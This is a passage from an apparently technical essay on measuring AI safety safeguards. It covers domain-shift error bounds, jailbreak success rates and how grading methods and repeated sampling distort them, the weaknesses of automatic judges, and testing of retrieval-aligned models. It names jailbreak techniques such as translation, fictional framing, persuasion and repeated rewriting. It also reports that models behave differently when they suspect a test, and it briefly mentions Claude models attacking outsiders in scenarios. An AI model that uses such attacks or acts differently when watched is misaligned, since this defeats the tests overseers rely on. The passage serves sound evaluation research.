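Here h is the classifier, and ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are its error rates on the source and target domains. The term d(S, T) measures how different the domains are for the class of classifiers that h belongs to. Any two classifiers in the class have a disagreement rate on source requests and another on target requests, and d(S, T) is twice the largest difference between these rates for any pair. The term λ is the lowest total error on the two domains that any single classifier in the class can achieve. If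 λ is large, no classifier in the class works well on both domains, so a low source error is no reason to expect a low target error.

With a source error of 0.5%, a d of 0.8 and a λ of 2%, the target error can be at most 42.5%, a bound too loose to be much help. Ben-David and colleagues ran into the same problem when they approximated a related bound for classifiers that sort product reviews into positive and negative. Classifiers trained on reviews of more distant kinds of product made more errors on clothing reviews, as the theory predicts. But when the training reviews were about books or DVDs, the distance term alone was well above one half, the error rate of a coin toss.

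For language models, the domains can differ so much that the bound rules out no error rate. Suppose two classifiers agree on every English request, but one refuses every Slovenian request and the other refuses none. A language model is flexible enough to act as either classifier, and so is a base model with a suitable prompt. In this case d has its maximum value of 2, so the bound allows an error rate of 100%, however well the actual model behaves.

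Estimating d from samples is also difficult. When a developer has m requests from each domain, the bound gains another term:

4 √[(2D log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m],

where 1 − δ is the level of confidence and D is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different labellings a class of classifiers can produce. According to *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017), a neural network's VC dimension is typically at least as large as its number of parameters. With 7 billion parameters, the extra term stays above 1 until each sample contains nearly 7 trillion requests.

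D is smaller for a fixed prompt, because the weights stay the same and only the prompt text varies. For prompts of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, D is at most about 15,000, and 8 million requests are enough to bring the term below 1. The bound can still be too loose to be useful, because d can be close to 2.

Estimating λ requires correct labels for target requests. As Ben-David and colleagues point out, anyone with enough of these would not need to rely on the source domain. Estimating d requires only unlabelled target requests, but nobody has these for a kind of request that no one anticipated.

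Later research has improved on the 2010 result. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) describes earlier bounds as vacuous in practice or unreliable. Its own bound, which relies on training one classifier to disagree with another, gave meaningful limits on error across a wide range of classification benchmarks. That bound still needs unlabelled examples from the new domain, and *ODD* (2025) notes that the difference between domains is generally hard to estimate. For a safety test, the 2010 bound is more useful for listing what can go wrong than for calculating a limit on error.

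### How prompts and settings change the score

Researchers often test safeguards by attacking them and reporting an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the attack gets a harmful answer. This rate depends on what counts as a harmful request. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier benchmark. One of them asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts in the political activities category, they found one that would clearly violate OpenAI's policy to answer, seven that were borderline and two that were acceptable. When a test counts acceptable requests as harmful, a model gets a worse safety score for answering them helpfully.

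Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, kept the requests the same and varied the rest. They tried eight attacks on Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, using 50 harmful requests, and graded the results in three ways. Keyword matching counts an answer as a success if it contains no stock refusal phrase. The second method is a classifier trained on human preferences. In the third, the language model Qwen3-30B decides whether the answer refuses and how specific and convincing it is. These are some of the success rates, averaged over the three models:

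| Attack | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0 | 62.7 | 2.7 |
| Science-fiction setting | 66.0 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| Persuasion | 62.0 | 6.7 | 52.7 |
| All eight attacks | 68.3 | 20.0 | 26.8 |
| No attack | 12.7 | 1.3 | 8.0 |

Translation was the most successful attack according to the first two methods and the least successful according to the third. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of Vicuna's final answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Such an answer contains no refusal, but it also gives the user nothing harmful.

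The number of attempts mattered nearly as much. On Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of requests, compared with 32% for the science-fiction setting. When both were limited to five answers per request, the rewriting attack succeeded on 16% and the science-fiction setting on 66%. This change also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

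Someone can get a model to comply without an attack by repeating a request often enough. When Llama 2 gave one answer to each of 50 unmodified requests, it complied with none of them by any of the three scoring methods. When it gave 100 answers to each request at an ordinary sampling temperature, the share of requests with at least one compliant answer was 100% by keyword matching, 80% by the classifier and 50% by Qwen3-30B. One of the researchers read the answers informally and estimated the share at about 42%.

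If each answer has an independent chance p of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of getting past the system's safeguards, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1% for one attempt and about 60% for 90. A system can therefore score nearly perfectly on a test that samples each request once, even though a persistent user will eventually get past it. Comparisons between attacks can also be unfair if the attacks get different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison in which one attack succeeded 89% of the time and another 31%, but the first had 392 attempts per request and the second had one.

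Nguyen and colleagues used three small models, ran the full experiment once, and did not formally check their judges against human labels. The exact figures may not apply to current systems, but a fall from 96.0% to 2.7% is far too large to be chance. Comparing two published success rates requires knowing how the researchers graded the answers and how many they collected.

### Can automatic judges find the failures?

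A judge makes two kinds of error. If the true failure rate is α, and the judge flags a share t of real failures and a share f of safe answers, the reported rate will on average be

tα + f(1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each fail half the time. The judge is 80% accurate on both, yet it reports a failure rate of 46% for the first and 60% for the second. This happens if the judge flags 76% of failures and 16% of safe answers from the first system, and 90% of failures and 30% of safe answers from the second. Publishing a judge's overall accuracy is therefore not enough to make a comparison fair.

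When a system passes its test, the main concern is the failures the judge missed. If the judge catches only half of all failures, 200 tests with no flagged answers give an upper bound on the failure rate of about 3% instead of 1.5%.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automatic judges with 6,642 human labels on answers from four models under several attacks. On balanced sets of harmful and harmless answers, the judges were on average only slightly better than chance. Agreement between judges did not help much, since they were sometimes almost unanimous and wrong. Another automatic judge had flagged all 6,642 answers, but by the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of them harmful.

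People labelled only the answers that the first judge had flagged, which left out the many plain refusals that any judge can recognise. This makes the result look worse than it would in an ordinary test. The study also did not examine harmful answers that the first judge missed, so it provides little evidence about how often a system passes a test because of such misses.

The paper recommends a subset of 41 requests on which judges are more reliable, at about 70% accuracy. Scores on this subset are more trustworthy, but they cover a narrower set of harms that are easy to grade. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges are better at spotting explicit harms such as violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. A test limited to harms that judges grade well could leave out bad financial advice almost entirely.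 It would be better to keep such requests and have people grade a sample of the answers, including some that the judge passed.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because its input looks like a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of all six models it studied distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones to some extent. A model can carry this information without acting on it, so whether its behaviour changes matters more.

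*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 37 open models could tell test conversations from real ones. The best model scored 0.714 and people scored 0.819, where 0.5 is chance. Much of the models' ability came from recognising the format. On prompts whose format didn't reveal their purpose, the best score fell to 0.622, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 0.644 to chance.

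Nayan and colleagues also gave 35 models 200 harmful requests with different framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. The researchers conclude that benchmark scores tend to overstate safety. The drop under grading fits that conclusion, but the averages don't support it well because compliance was even lower when the models were told the situation was real. Perhaps any remark that draws attention to the consequences makes these models more careful.

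Most of these models are small, and stronger ones may be better at recognising tests. In the scenarios that followed the AISI incident, the newer Claude models attacked outsiders less but suspected a test more often. Adding more requests in the same style will not stop models from recognising tests, because the new requests carry the same cues. Developers can reduce the problem by copying the format of real traffic and by testing the same request in both a benchmark format and an everyday one.

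### Testing a model that retrieves its demonstrations

A developer who aligns a model with retrieved demonstrations knows exactly which examples are in the store, and so can measure how far each test request is from them. This is much harder with the training data of a finished commercial model.

The store and the test should come from different sources. Halloran took both from the same source, as did Chen and colleagues for their attack requests. Meade and colleagues came closer, by retrieving from one collection of offensive conversations and testing on another. Different sources can still overlap, so the overlap is worth checking. *ToolSafe* (2026), which trains a model to check the actions of AI agents, measures the similarity between each test item and its nearest training item, and reports the share of test items with similarity below 0.90 and below 0.80.

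A developer can use the same measurement to break down the results. These numbers are invented:

| Similarity to nearest demonstration | Share of traffic | Tests | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | 70% | 200 | 1 | 0.5% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 25% | 200 | 6 | 3% |
| Below 0.6 | 5% | 200 | 40 | 20% |

The failure rate is 7.8% across the whole test and 2.1% when each row is weighted by its share of traffic. Neither figure shows that the failures are concentrated among distant requests, which the developer needs to know to decide what to add to the store or where to set a minimum similarity.

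The similarity measure should be the one the search uses. RAG-Pref searches stored responses rather than stored requests, so a request can closely resemble a stored one and still be far from the refusal paired with it. Recording the nearest refusal and the nearest helpful answer separately also helps, because the closest demonstration may show the wrong response, as with the stranger's login key.

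Removing a whole topic from the store is a more direct test of coverage. The developer runs the requests on that topic with the full store, with the topic removed, and with no demonstrations. Suppose the failure rates are 4%, 18% and 22%. The demonstrations then reduce the failure rate by 18 percentage points, and 14 of those points depend on having examples of the topic. If the failure rate with the topic removed were 6%, most of the protection would come from examples on other topics. Repeating this for several topics shows whether the result is typical, but each topic needs enough requests. With 20 requests and no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is still 14%.

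Deleting every example with a given label may not remove a topic completely, since a request about remote access can also involve stolen passwords. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) addresses this in an experiment that changes a model's weights using one category of harm and tests the model on another. A language model labels every example with all the categories it belongs to, and the researchers check by hand that no examples of the test category remain. Karouzos and colleagues use a similar design, training on cybercrime and testing on violence. In *StepShield* (2026), removing one category of examples from the prompt of a model that monitors AI agents hardly affected its performance on that category.

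Held-out topics also only approximate unforeseen requests, because the developer had to think of each topic in order to remove it. Requests that the developer never thought of may be more unusual.

Each harmful request should also have a harmless partner with similar wording, as with the requests to add a login key from a stranger and from a new laptop. The score is the share of pairs in which the model handles both requests correctly, so a model that refuses everything gets zero. *How I Aligned Your Model* tests models on harmless partners of harmful prompts. Dai and Patel had a language model rewrite 1,492 harmful prompts as safe ones of similar style and length, and used the safe versions as demonstrations. The same method could produce test pairs if someone checks that the rewritten requests are harmless.

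Pairs of requests with nearly the same wording are especially informative when a model retrieves its demonstrations, because both requests will often retrieve nearly the same examples. A model that adds the laptop key but refuses to add the stranger's must be using the difference between the requests, while a model that treats both alike may only be copying the retrieved examples.
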